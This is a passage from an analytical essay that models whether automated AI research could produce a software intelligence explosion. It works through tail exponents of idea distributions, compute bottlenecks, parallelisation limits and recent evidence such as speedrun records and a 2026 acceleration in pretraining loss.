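If inputs merely grew more slowly, efficiency growth would settle at a lower rate instead of fading away. The slowdown could be sharper than the model predicts if computing power were affected, because companies would also lose the gains from using existing methods at larger scale. It would be milder, or might not happen at all, if AI systems did a growing amount of research themselves.

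A plateau in inputs would also make the exponents much easier to estimate. While efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, researchers can estimate only the ratio of the exponents, r. With constant inputs, A^β grows linearly whatever the value of λ, so researchers could estimate β directly from the rate at which progress slowed.

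## 2025 to 2026: what happens when AI systems make the draws

When AI systems do the research, research effort can keep growing even if a company stops adding computers. Better algorithms let the company run more automated researchers on the same hardware, and those researchers look for still better algorithms. If progress keeps accelerating in this way, the result is a software intelligence explosion. That depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

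The results for α in the next three subsections are new derivations, which add this feedback loop to Kortum's and Jones's models.

### The feedback loop

Suppose AI systems can do everything human researchers do, and doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, lets a company run twice as many of them. With fixed hardware, the number of new draws per year is then proportional to A, which in Kortum's model is proportional to K^(1/α). If A and K both start at 1,

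new draws per year = c × K^(1/α)

where c is the rate at which the stock of draws grows at the start. After t years, the level of efficiency is

A = (1 + c × t × (α − 1)/α)^(1/(α − 1))

If α is above 1, the expression in the outer brackets grows by the same amount every year. In the long run, A rises in proportion to t^(1/(α−1)), and its growth rate falls toward zero. If α is below 1, the expression shrinks and the exponent is negative, so A becomes infinite when the expression reaches zero, after α/((1 − α) × c) years. If α equals 1, A grows exponentially, as e^(ct).

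Each doubling of A needs 2^α times as many draws as the one before, but twice as many researchers make them, so it takes 2^(α−1) times as long. At α = 1.5, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last. At α = 0.8, each takes 13 percent less time, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, much as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1.

In the table, automated researchers take over at the current pace of research, with c at 1.10 as in the earlier worked example.

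| α | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.4-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.9-fold | 8-fold | 22-fold |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 3-fold | 240-fold | 59,000-fold |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 5-fold | infinite after 3.6 years | – |
| 0.48 | 0.70 | infinite after 10 months | – | – |

At α = 2.7 the loop hardly matters, because constant research effort would already give a 2.5-fold gain in ten years. At α = 1 constant effort would give only a 12-fold gain. The model breaks down where it gives an infinite value, because no real algorithm can be infinitely efficient.

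There might well be far more automated researchers at the start than the people they replace. If they made ten times as many draws from the first day, everything in the table would happen ten times faster, but the threshold would stay at α = 1.

If researchers duplicate each other's work, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The loop then accelerates when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r, the returns to research, is greater than 1.

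### Experiments need computers

Automated researchers also need computers to run experiments on. Suppose labour has a share s in research effort and computing has the rest, so that

research effort = (number of researchers)^s × (computing for experiments)^(1−s)

With computing fixed, doubling A multiplies research effort by only 2^s, and each doubling takes 2^(α−s) times as long as the one before. The loop accelerates only if α is below s. At α = 1 and s = 1/3, ten years of automated research would raise efficiency 24-fold instead of 59,000-fold.

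Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill raised this objection in November 2025. With computing's share at about two thirds, their estimates of r fall to a third of their original values, which puts all of them below 1. In the sampling model, α would have to be below one third for r to exceed 1.

The formula above assumes that researchers can partly make up for missing computers, for example by designing better experiments. How well they can do so depends on the elasticity of substitution. If wages double relative to the price of computing and companies respond by doubling their computing per employee, the elasticity is 1, as in the formula. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what other values would mean. Translated into tail exponents, their conditions are:

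| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | α below 1 |
| Exactly 1 | α below s |
| Below 1 | impossible, because α is positive |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers is below 1, a fixed amount of computing limits how far research effort can rise. With an elasticity of 0.5 and an initial computing share of two thirds, even an unlimited number of researchers would raise research effort by only 50 percent.

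Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. But experiments also required more computing as models grew. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing, the estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

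The data cannot show which of the two is correct. Companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes each company's number of near-frontier experiments constant. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

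Even if the elasticity is below 1, progress could accelerate for a while before computing runs short. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying this, and as saying that it knew of no good estimate of how long the acceleration could last. It might be short, because with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in the number of researchers would cut labour's share from one third to about 5 percent.

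### The tail beyond the data

With a Pareto tail, r stays constant as the search continues, but with most other tails it changes. Data on past progress show only its recent value. Whether a loop keeps accelerating therefore depends on draws better than any researchers have found so far.

If the distribution is lognormal, a feedback loop that accelerates at first can later slow down. For example, if r is 1.2 when researchers have made a million draws, it then falls roughly in proportion to 1/√(ln K), where K is the stock of draws. By the time r reaches 1, efficiency has risen about 430-fold and the stock of draws about 260-fold. The growth rate of efficiency never exceeds 1.4 times its starting value, and it declines once r falls below 1. With a Pareto tail and the same initial r, the growth rate would be 2.7 times its starting value after a 430-fold gain in efficiency, and would still be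 rising.

But the outcome depends heavily on the starting value of r. If r started at 2 instead of 1.2, the lognormal loop would accelerate until efficiency had risen by more than 20 orders of magnitude. Software would probably reach some physical limit before the thin tail ended the acceleration.

An exponential distribution rules out an explosion if researchers have to try ideas one at a time. The best of K draws rises with the logarithm of K, so r is 1/ln K, or about 0.07 after a million draws.

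In Jones's model, N ingredients can be combined in 2^N ways, which makes an explosion possible again. With AI researchers, the number of new ingredients per year is proportional to A. If recipes follow an exponential distribution, A is proportional to N, so both grow exponentially. If they follow a normal distribution, A grows like the square root of N, and progress is roughly linear in time.

For the Weibull family, the best recipe grows like N^(1/w), so progress explodes whenever w is below 1. At w = 0.5, for example, the chance that a recipe exceeds x is e^(−√x). This tail falls faster than any power of x, but A grows with the square of N. Progress also explodes with a lognormal distribution. These results depend on Jones's assumption that researchers can evaluate all recipes without using resources. If each evaluation takes computing time, fixed hardware limits the number of draws and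 the earlier results apply.

A ceiling on efficiency ends any explosion. If no algorithm can be more than 1,000 times as efficient as today's, the number of automated researchers can never exceed 1,000 times its starting value. But a distant ceiling has little effect on growth until efficiency gets close to it. At α = 0.8 and c = 1.10, efficiency rises 1,000-fold in 2.7 years and ten-billion-fold in 3.6 years if the ceiling is well above those levels.

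### How far and how fast

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated an explosion in which software progress eventually reaches a ceiling. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This increases research labour 900-fold, but computing power for experiments stays fixed.

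In the simplest version of Davidson and Houlden's model, labour and computing each have a share of one half, so researchers who think 30 times as fast speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by only 2.8, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The two changes together make software progress 15 times as fast. Estimates based on surveys of researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

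Progress after this initial jump depends on r, which they define here as the returns to labour alone, with computing fixed. They started from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it much as Eth and Davidson had done, first up to 4 and then down to 1.7 for fixed hardware. They then lowered it to 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, because software would by then be closer to its limits. Small changes in any of these steps would move the result across the threshold. With labour's share at one half and no duplication, an r of 1.2 corresponds to an α of about 0.4.

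They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software of the first fully automated company. Training that software might take 100 to a million times (2 to 6 orders of magnitude) as much computation as a person's lifetime of learning. Human learning might itself be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude short of what is possible, because its curriculum and learning algorithms could be better.

In the simulations, r falls by a constant amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 only a sixth of the way there, and progress then slows. Forethought gives the following probabilities:

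| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A "year" of AI progress includes the recent contributions of both software and growing hardware. In the simulation, software supplies all of the progress, so three years' worth of AI progress means six years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden have little faith in the exact numbers. The steady fall in r is an assumption about the distribution of undiscovered ideas. With a lognormal tail, r would fall quickly at first and then more slowly, without ever reaching zero.

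### While people still do part of the research

Current AI systems assist researchers without replacing them all, so a test that works before full automation is useful. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the response of research effort to more capable AI, and the response of capability to better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration.

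The test sets the returns to research at 1 and measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 0.065 points for each 1 percent gain in efficiency. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026. To pass the test, switching to the newer model would have to make research about 75 percent more productive.

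The best available comparison gives a lower figure. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on the index over the preceding period. If AI had provided no benefit at the start of that period, productivity rose about 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, but they think the productivity gain per point has been rising.

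Their conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on the value of r. The highest estimate they cite, tenfold efficiency growth a year, gives an r of 2.1 in the earlier worked example. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent per point, and a gain of 9 percent would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. At an r of 0.37, the threshold would be over 40 percent.

Progress could also come in spurts. If training consists of two steps that each use half the computing, and AI cuts the computing for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency roughly doubles. Progress then stops until AI can improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues also note that if new algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, capability will stall on fixed hardware however good the algorithms become.

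But hardware may not stay fixed, because more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Davidson and Houlden analysed such linked loops with Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. As Cunningham and colleagues describe the result, whether growth becomes explosive depends on the strength of the whole network of sectors.

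Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain accelerating growth can do so together. Suppose a 1 percent increase in the level of either software or hardware raises that sector's own yearly additions by 0.6 percent and the other sector's by 0.5 percent. Neither sector can sustain an acceleration alone, because its own additions rise by less than 1 percent. But when both levels rise by 1 percent, both yearly additions rise by 1.1 percent, so growth accelerates. This combined loop would probably be slower than one that runs through software alone, because companies have to build chips and data centres.

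### More researchers or better ones

In the simple loop, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many different tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them with a given amount of compute.

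AI's efficiency and capability must both improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same computing over more tasks. But AI never has to take over every task, as long as the share that needs people shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli's Pareto distribution describes the length of research tasks, not the productivity of ideas. Its exponent, 1.31, comes from how long skilled people took on 96 tasks used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Each time the length of task that AI can complete doubles, AI automates 60 percent of the work that still needed people. A lower exponent would slow automation and make an explosion less likely, which is the opposite of the effect of a lower α for ideas.

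An explosion requires returns to research above 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli's main estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published estimates. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, but 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

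The estimate for efficiency comes from dividing its growth rate, 0.92 in logarithms, by the growth rate of staff, 0.86. Tadepalli leaves out computing for experiments. The earlier worked example includes it, and dividing by the 1.10 used there would give 0.84. This choice alone can therefore move the estimate from above the threshold to below it.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) goes further and assumes that some ideas are out of reach for a given AI system, however many copies a company runs. It compares ideas to apples on a tree, where a robot picks the low apples more cheaply than a person but cannot reach the high ones. If 60 percent of the apples are within the robot's reach, unlimited robot labour still leaves 40 percent on the tree. Each new generation of AI therefore brings a one-time jump in progress, after which people have to find the ideas it cannot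 reach.

The loop can still sustain itself if each batch of ideas makes the next AI system capable enough to find an even larger batch. This requires enough undiscovered ideas just beyond what the current system can find. Those ideas could run out even if the average return to past research was high.

Cunningham and Shetty contrast their model with Kortum's, in which the best draw so far summarizes all past research. In their model, it also matters who did the research. An algorithm that only people have worked on still has many easy improvements left ("low apples"), while an equally efficient one that agents have already improved has few.

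Cunningham and Shetty cite an experiment from early 2026, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model. Over two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together shortened training by roughly 11 percent. If these had been independent draws in a single new technology, we would expect only about seven to beat all the previous ones, and fewer given the earlier human work. But the agent was making many small changes whose benefits added up, and Karpathy did not consider them groundbreaking research. In April 2026, Cunningham and Shetty judged that agents could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on such problems before getting stuck. That judgement applies to the models of the time, and their theory implies that better models would get further before getting stuck.

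### Chance and delay

The formulas so far treat progress as smooth, although in the sampling model it happens only when a draw beats the previous best. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) let improvements arrive at random times, more often as AI gets better. They proved that the threshold for an explosion stays at r = 1. In their model, chance affects when an explosion happens but not whether it does.

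The timing of the explosion can vary a great deal. In one example, each improvement doubles the quality of AI software. The first takes 4.5 months on average, and each later one takes 24 percent less time than the one before. The expected time to the explosion is 19 months, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 32 months. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left, so when the expected time is down to one month, the 90 percent range is still about 0.5 to 1.7 months.

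Another of their results applies directly to Pareto draws, although they do not make the connection. Suppose AI software is a single technology and the number of automated researchers is proportional to A. A new draw beats the best so far with a probability proportional to A^(−α), so records arrive at a rate proportional to A^(1−α). Each record multiplies A by more than y with probability y^(−α). The time to the explosion then follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 1/(1 − α) times the current average wait for a record. At α = 0.8, the mean is five times that wait, and the 90 percent range is about two to nine times. If AI software combines many technologies, each record has less effect and the date is more predictable.

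Small improvements make timing more predictable, but acceleration is still hard to recognise early. If r is the same as in the 19-month example and each improvement is 5 percent, Li and colleagues' formula implies that an observer would need about 45 improvements to tell acceleration from steady growth with 5 percent error rates. By then, software would be about nine times as good. The observer would also have to see every improvement and know how often they arrived at first.

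Training takes time as well. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes this as a major obstacle, since each new generation of AI could take months to train, but one that companies could probably find ways around. Li and colleagues showed that any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research prevents infinite progress in finite time. Progress could still accelerate dramatically. If r is 1.39 and the delay is three months, the logarithm of A eventually grows about 3.7-fold a year.

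### Can a million researchers work at once?

Independent draws can all be made in parallel, because no researcher has to wait for another's result, but real research often proceeds in steps. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test one change before they know what to try next.

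The exponent λ does not fully capture this limit. At λ = 0.4, a million times as many researchers would still make progress 250 times as fast, and adding more could speed it up without limit. Trammell instead assumes that at any moment there is a maximum amount of research effort that people or AI systems can use productively. Better tools, such as accurate simulators, faster chips and software that coordinates teams of agents, raise that maximum.

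The sampling model can represent this by letting the maximum grow in proportion to A^p. Once the limit binds, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(p−α). Suppose α is 0.8, so that the loop would explode without the limit. If p is at least 1, the maximum keeps up with the number of researchers and the limit has no effect. At p = 0.9, growth still accelerates, but more slowly. At p = 0.8, the growth rate is constant, and at lower values growth slows over time. These cases broadly match the ones Trammell describes, though the formula is a simplification.

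Nobody has measured how fast this maximum rises. AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people, because copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results instantly. But copies of one model also tend to have the same biases and may all pursue the same ideas. In the sampling model, this means their draws are correlated, so a million of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent draws.

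Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

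## 2023 to 2026: steady progress or jumps in AI software

In the sampling model, a technology improves only when a draw beats the best one so far, so progress should come in jumps. Yet many measures of AI progress follow fairly smooth trends, with an occasional sharp break such as the one in 2026. Pareto draws can produce a smooth trend if AI software consists of many separate technologies. A trend can also look smooth when it includes a few very large discoveries.

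### How smooth Pareto draws can be

Jones's equation for the best of K Pareto draws is K × Z^(−α) = ε, where ε is an exponential random variable with a mean of one. Taking logarithms gives

ln Z = (ln K + noise) / α

where the noise is −ln ε. Its standard deviation is 1.28, however large K is. At α = 1, the best draw is therefore typically a factor of 3.6 above or below its trend, and at α = 3 a factor of 1.5.

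A record arrives about once each time K grows 2.7-fold, and the median record multiplies Z by 2^(1/α), which is 2 at α = 1 and 1.26 at α = 3. Suppose the stock of draws triples in a year, as in the earlier worked example for AI companies. For Z to rise by more than a factor of y, the best of the 2K new draws has to beat y times the best of the K old ones. With a Pareto tail, multiplying the old draws by y has the same effect as having y^α times as many of them. The chance that the winner is a new draw is then

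2K / (2K + K × y^α) = 2 / (2 + y^α)

At α = 1, Z triples in an average year, but one year in three brings no new record and one in twenty brings a gain of more than 38-fold.

A thinner tail makes the jumps smaller, but it slows growth in the same proportion. At α = 3, the average yearly gain is 44 percent, but the gain is more than 3.4-fold in one year in twenty and still zero in a third of years. Progress in a single technology is therefore equally jerky relative to its trend at any α.

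Combining technologies makes progress smoother. If the level of AI software is the geometric average of J independent technologies, averaging their logarithms divides the noise by √J. For each technology, the table uses an α of 1 and a stock of draws that triples every year, so average growth is threefold a year in every row.

| Technologies, J | Records per year | Effect of the median record on the whole | Yearly gain in about two thirds of years |
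|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 100% | none to 10-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 7% | 2.0- to 4.5-fold |
| 100 | 110 | 0.7% | 2.6- to 3.4-fold |

If the improvements multiply instead, as in the computer chip example, the total grows J times as fast and the noise is √J times as large, so the ratio of noise to growth is the same in both cases.

A smooth trend is therefore no evidence of a thin tail. Half of all records in the table at least double the level of their technology, yet with 100 technologies the total hardly deviates from its trend. These jumps average out only if the technologies improve independently. A new model design that improves all of them at once moves the total as much as if there were only one technology.

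### One very large innovation

The Transformer, which replaced the older LSTM design from 2017 onwards, is the obvious candidate for a jump. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated its efficiency gain at sevenfold. On a log scale, that is only about 20 percent of nine years of progress, and the pace did not clearly fall afterwards. This looks like a steady stream of ideas in which even the most famous one was worth less than two years of ordinary research.

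Gundlach and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, because they let an innovation's value depend on the amount of computing. They estimate that at the scale of 2023, the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain, or 72 percent of the total gain in logarithmic terms. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide computing between larger models and more data, added a factor of 3.7. The other changes they examined together added a factor of 2.6, most of them less than 1.5 each. They describe progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of design.

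Under the sampling model, the logarithms of the inventive steps follow an exponential distribution. Changing α only rescales them, so the predicted shares of the total in such a list do not depend on α. Gundlach and colleagues compare about eight innovations. If eight steps come from a single Pareto distribution, the largest should account for 34 percent of the total on average, and the chance that it accounts for 72 percent or more is about 1 in 1,000.

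The Transformer seems too large an improvement for the Pareto model to explain, even with a very fat tail. It may belong to a different pool of ideas from the small refinements, with its own tail exponent. However, the 352-fold estimate is fragile because the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

The same experiments suggest that the smaller technologies may not be independent. At small scale, multiplying the gains from the individual changes predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. In logarithms, a third of the expected gain disappeared because the changes overlapped.

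A single large discovery can also produce a smooth trend. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so measured efficiency kept rising as companies steadily expanded their training runs, even without new ideas.

Good draws are also harder to recognise when their benefits depend on scale. An idea that helps only at large scale can look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so researchers who test ideas on small models may already have discarded some excellent ones.

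In a February 2026 review, Epoch AI gives scale a large role but doubts that it explains everything. Published estimates of efficiency growth, including their error ranges, run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review's best guess, counting all stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain, which is hard to reconcile with their similar designs.

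The review's other explanation is better training data, which would account for the large gains of the preceding year, when training compute grew little. Part of the improvement comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation fits poorly with the idea of a draw, because its gains depend on a larger model that someone has already paid to train.

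### Many small ones

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the researcher Steven Byrnes tries to break the total down by type, though he stresses that he has never trained a language model. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, add up to a factor of perhaps 10, or about 30 percent a year. Another type is engineering work that makes a given algorithm run faster on given chips. This work never ends because chips keep changing, but the gains from each round are limited, since no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip.

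As a check, Byrnes looked at the cost of matching GPT-2, which fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 with Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat. A possible breakdown of this 600-fold fall is:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they illustrate how several technologies with modest gains can multiply into a large one.

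Byrnes also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about 2-fold, and every once in a while about 10-fold. A Pareto distribution with a median step of 1.2 has an α of 3.8. One step in 14 would then be at least 2-fold, but only about one in 6,000 would be at least 10-fold. If Amodei's description is accurate, a single Pareto distribution produces too few 10-fold steps, and a mixture of technologies with different exponents would fit better. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figures partly count hardware gains as algorithmic ones, so they are only rough evidence.

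### Records from speedruns

A long series of records in one task could, in principle, reveal the shape of the tail. With a Pareto distribution, the percentage gain from one record to the next stays the same on average. With an exponential distribution, the gain at the nth record shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and with a lognormal distribution, in proportion to 1/√n.

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) measured this decline in speedrunning records, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and in the best published results on machine learning benchmarks. The table compares the paper's estimates with what each distribution implies.

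| Distribution or data | Exponent of n in the size of the n-th step |
|---|---|
| Pareto | 0 |
| Lognormal | about −0.5 |
| Exponential or normal | about −1 |
| Machine learning benchmarks | −0.57 (95% range −0.69 to −0.46) |
| Video game speedruns | −1.30 (95% range −1.51 to −1.08) |

Taken literally, the benchmark results fit a lognormal tail and not a Pareto one. But the benchmarks averaged fewer than four improvements each, and the longest series had 13. Erdil and Sevilla could not tell whether the steps shrink as a power of n or exponentially. They also started numbering at each benchmark's first result, although researchers had already been making draws in the same field for years.

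Erdil and Sevilla measured benchmark improvements in the log odds of an error, and the same discoveries would show a different pattern if measured in training compute. Speedrun improvements must eventually shrink because every game has a shortest possible time. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that the benchmarks were far from saturated and that sudden large improvements were unlikely but possible.

Even if we knew the tail was Pareto, a short series would give a poor estimate of α. The standard error is α divided by the square root of the number of steps. With ten steps and an estimate of 2, the 95 percent range runs from about 1 to 3.4. Ten more records in one technology would require a 22,000-fold increase in the stock of draws, which would take nine years if the stock tripled every year.

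The NanoGPT speedrun has many more records. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on eight chips as fast as they can. The baseline listed by the *modded-nanogpt* project took 45 minutes in 2024. By March 2026, 77 records had cut the time to under a minute and a half. The average record made training about 5 percent faster, which corresponds to an α of about 22 if the speedrun is treated as a single technology.

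The contest cannot be modeled as independent draws for a single technology, because 77 records would then require about 10^33 draws. Contestants start from the current best program and change part of it. The contest therefore resembles either a collection of many technologies or Howitt's variant of Kortum's model, in which the quality of new ideas rises with the best one so far.

The individual changes are also more equal in size than the sampling model predicts. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that saved roughly 0.5 to 4 seconds each and 28 seconds in total. The largest accounts for 14 percent of the total, while the largest of 16 exponentially distributed steps should account for about 21 percent. Any tiny improvements left off the list would change this comparison, but none of the listed changes was a large jump like the Transformer.

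Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), supports this picture. Most records in the contest's medium-sized track are modest improvements, and none of the contest's algorithms clearly helps more at larger scale. Gundlach estimates from the whole series that efficiency has grown about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2. That is much slower than the contest's pace, because the contestants caught up on seven years of progress in two years.

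The contest's rules help explain the lack of large jumps. They fix the size of the model and the data, which excludes the kinds of change that Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI consider most important.

Another limitation of most speedrun records is that nobody counts the failed attempts. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI models, counted them when it ran AI agents on a version of the contest in which they could change only the optimizer and a few settings. In about 10,000 runs, the agents cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930, a gain of 2 percent. If people had previously made 10,000 attempts, the agents doubled the number of draws, and a 2 percent gain implies an α of about 34. Fewer previous attempts would imply a higher α.

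An α that high describes a nearly exhausted area of research and doesn't generalize to AI software as a whole, where researchers can switch to other areas once one yields little.

### The break in early 2026

The sharpest recent break appears in data that OpenAI kept private until its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released them in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) reports the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models, which measures how well they predict unseen text after pretraining alone. Lower is better, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models below 0.8.

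Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining still has room to improve.

Converting loss into efficiency requires an assumption about how much of the loss is unavoidable. Gundlach and colleagues found that the avoidable part falls by about 6 percent per doubling of compute. If that also holds for OpenAI's models and the unavoidable loss is 0.3, the combined gain from better algorithms and more compute rose from about 1.5-fold to about 21-fold a year. If the unavoidable loss is instead zero, the gain rose from 1.3-fold to 7-fold a year.

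Some of the break could be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact too. The post treats an artefact as unlikely and the leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 as real.

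Chance is a possible explanation only if progress is very lumpy. In a single technology with α = 1, a gain of at least 21-fold has about a 9 percent chance in any year, even if people do research the same way as before. With ten independent technologies, a gain that large would be practically impossible. The improvement also continued over several models, which does not look like one lucky draw.

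Otherwise something about research must have changed. Researchers could have made more draws, chosen their draws better, or found a richer pool of ideas. In the sampling model, these changes have identical effects on progress, so the loss curve alone can never show which explanation is right. If very good ideas become m times as common among new draws, the best draw rises exactly as it would with m times as many draws from the old pool.

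Suppose the stock of draws had been tripling every year, and each new draw suddenly became worth m of the old ones. After nine months, the effective stock would be 1 + 1.28 × m times its original size. For progress to average seven times its earlier pace over those nine months, the effective stock would have to grow about 320-fold, so m would have to be about 250, regardless of α.

A sudden 250-fold improvement in research is hard to believe. Even the hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research computing used for AI coding does not show one, because coding agents still need computing power to run their experiments.

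A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI released a backlog of research ideas. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it completed around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, researchers kept finding better ideas at an ordinary pace, but no released model used them until OpenAI solved its problems with large training runs. Solving them would also have let OpenAI catch up on computing power.

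The numbers are compatible with this. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the models of late 2026, loss fell by about 0.05 a year on average, about twice the slow pace and a third of the fast one. A backlog can explain a burst of progress but not a lasting acceleration, so the next year of data should be a good test of that explanation. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

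Data from other companies would help too. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code.

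### More draws or a richer pool

That later stage seems to have drawn on a richer pool of ideas, or at least a new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress since 2023 on three of four measures of capability. The best fit uses separate trends for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

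The sampling model would produce this pattern if researchers opened up a technology with few past draws. Suppose they have made 10,000 draws in an old technology and 100 in a new one, and then make 100 more in each. The total number of draws grows by 1 percent in the old technology but doubles in the new one. At the same α, the new technology improves far faster at first, and the gap in growth rates narrows as its draws accumulate.

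The timing at different companies also suggests a new pool. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. People attributed Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with research, but nobody had explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Both speedups would have the same explanation if each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning.

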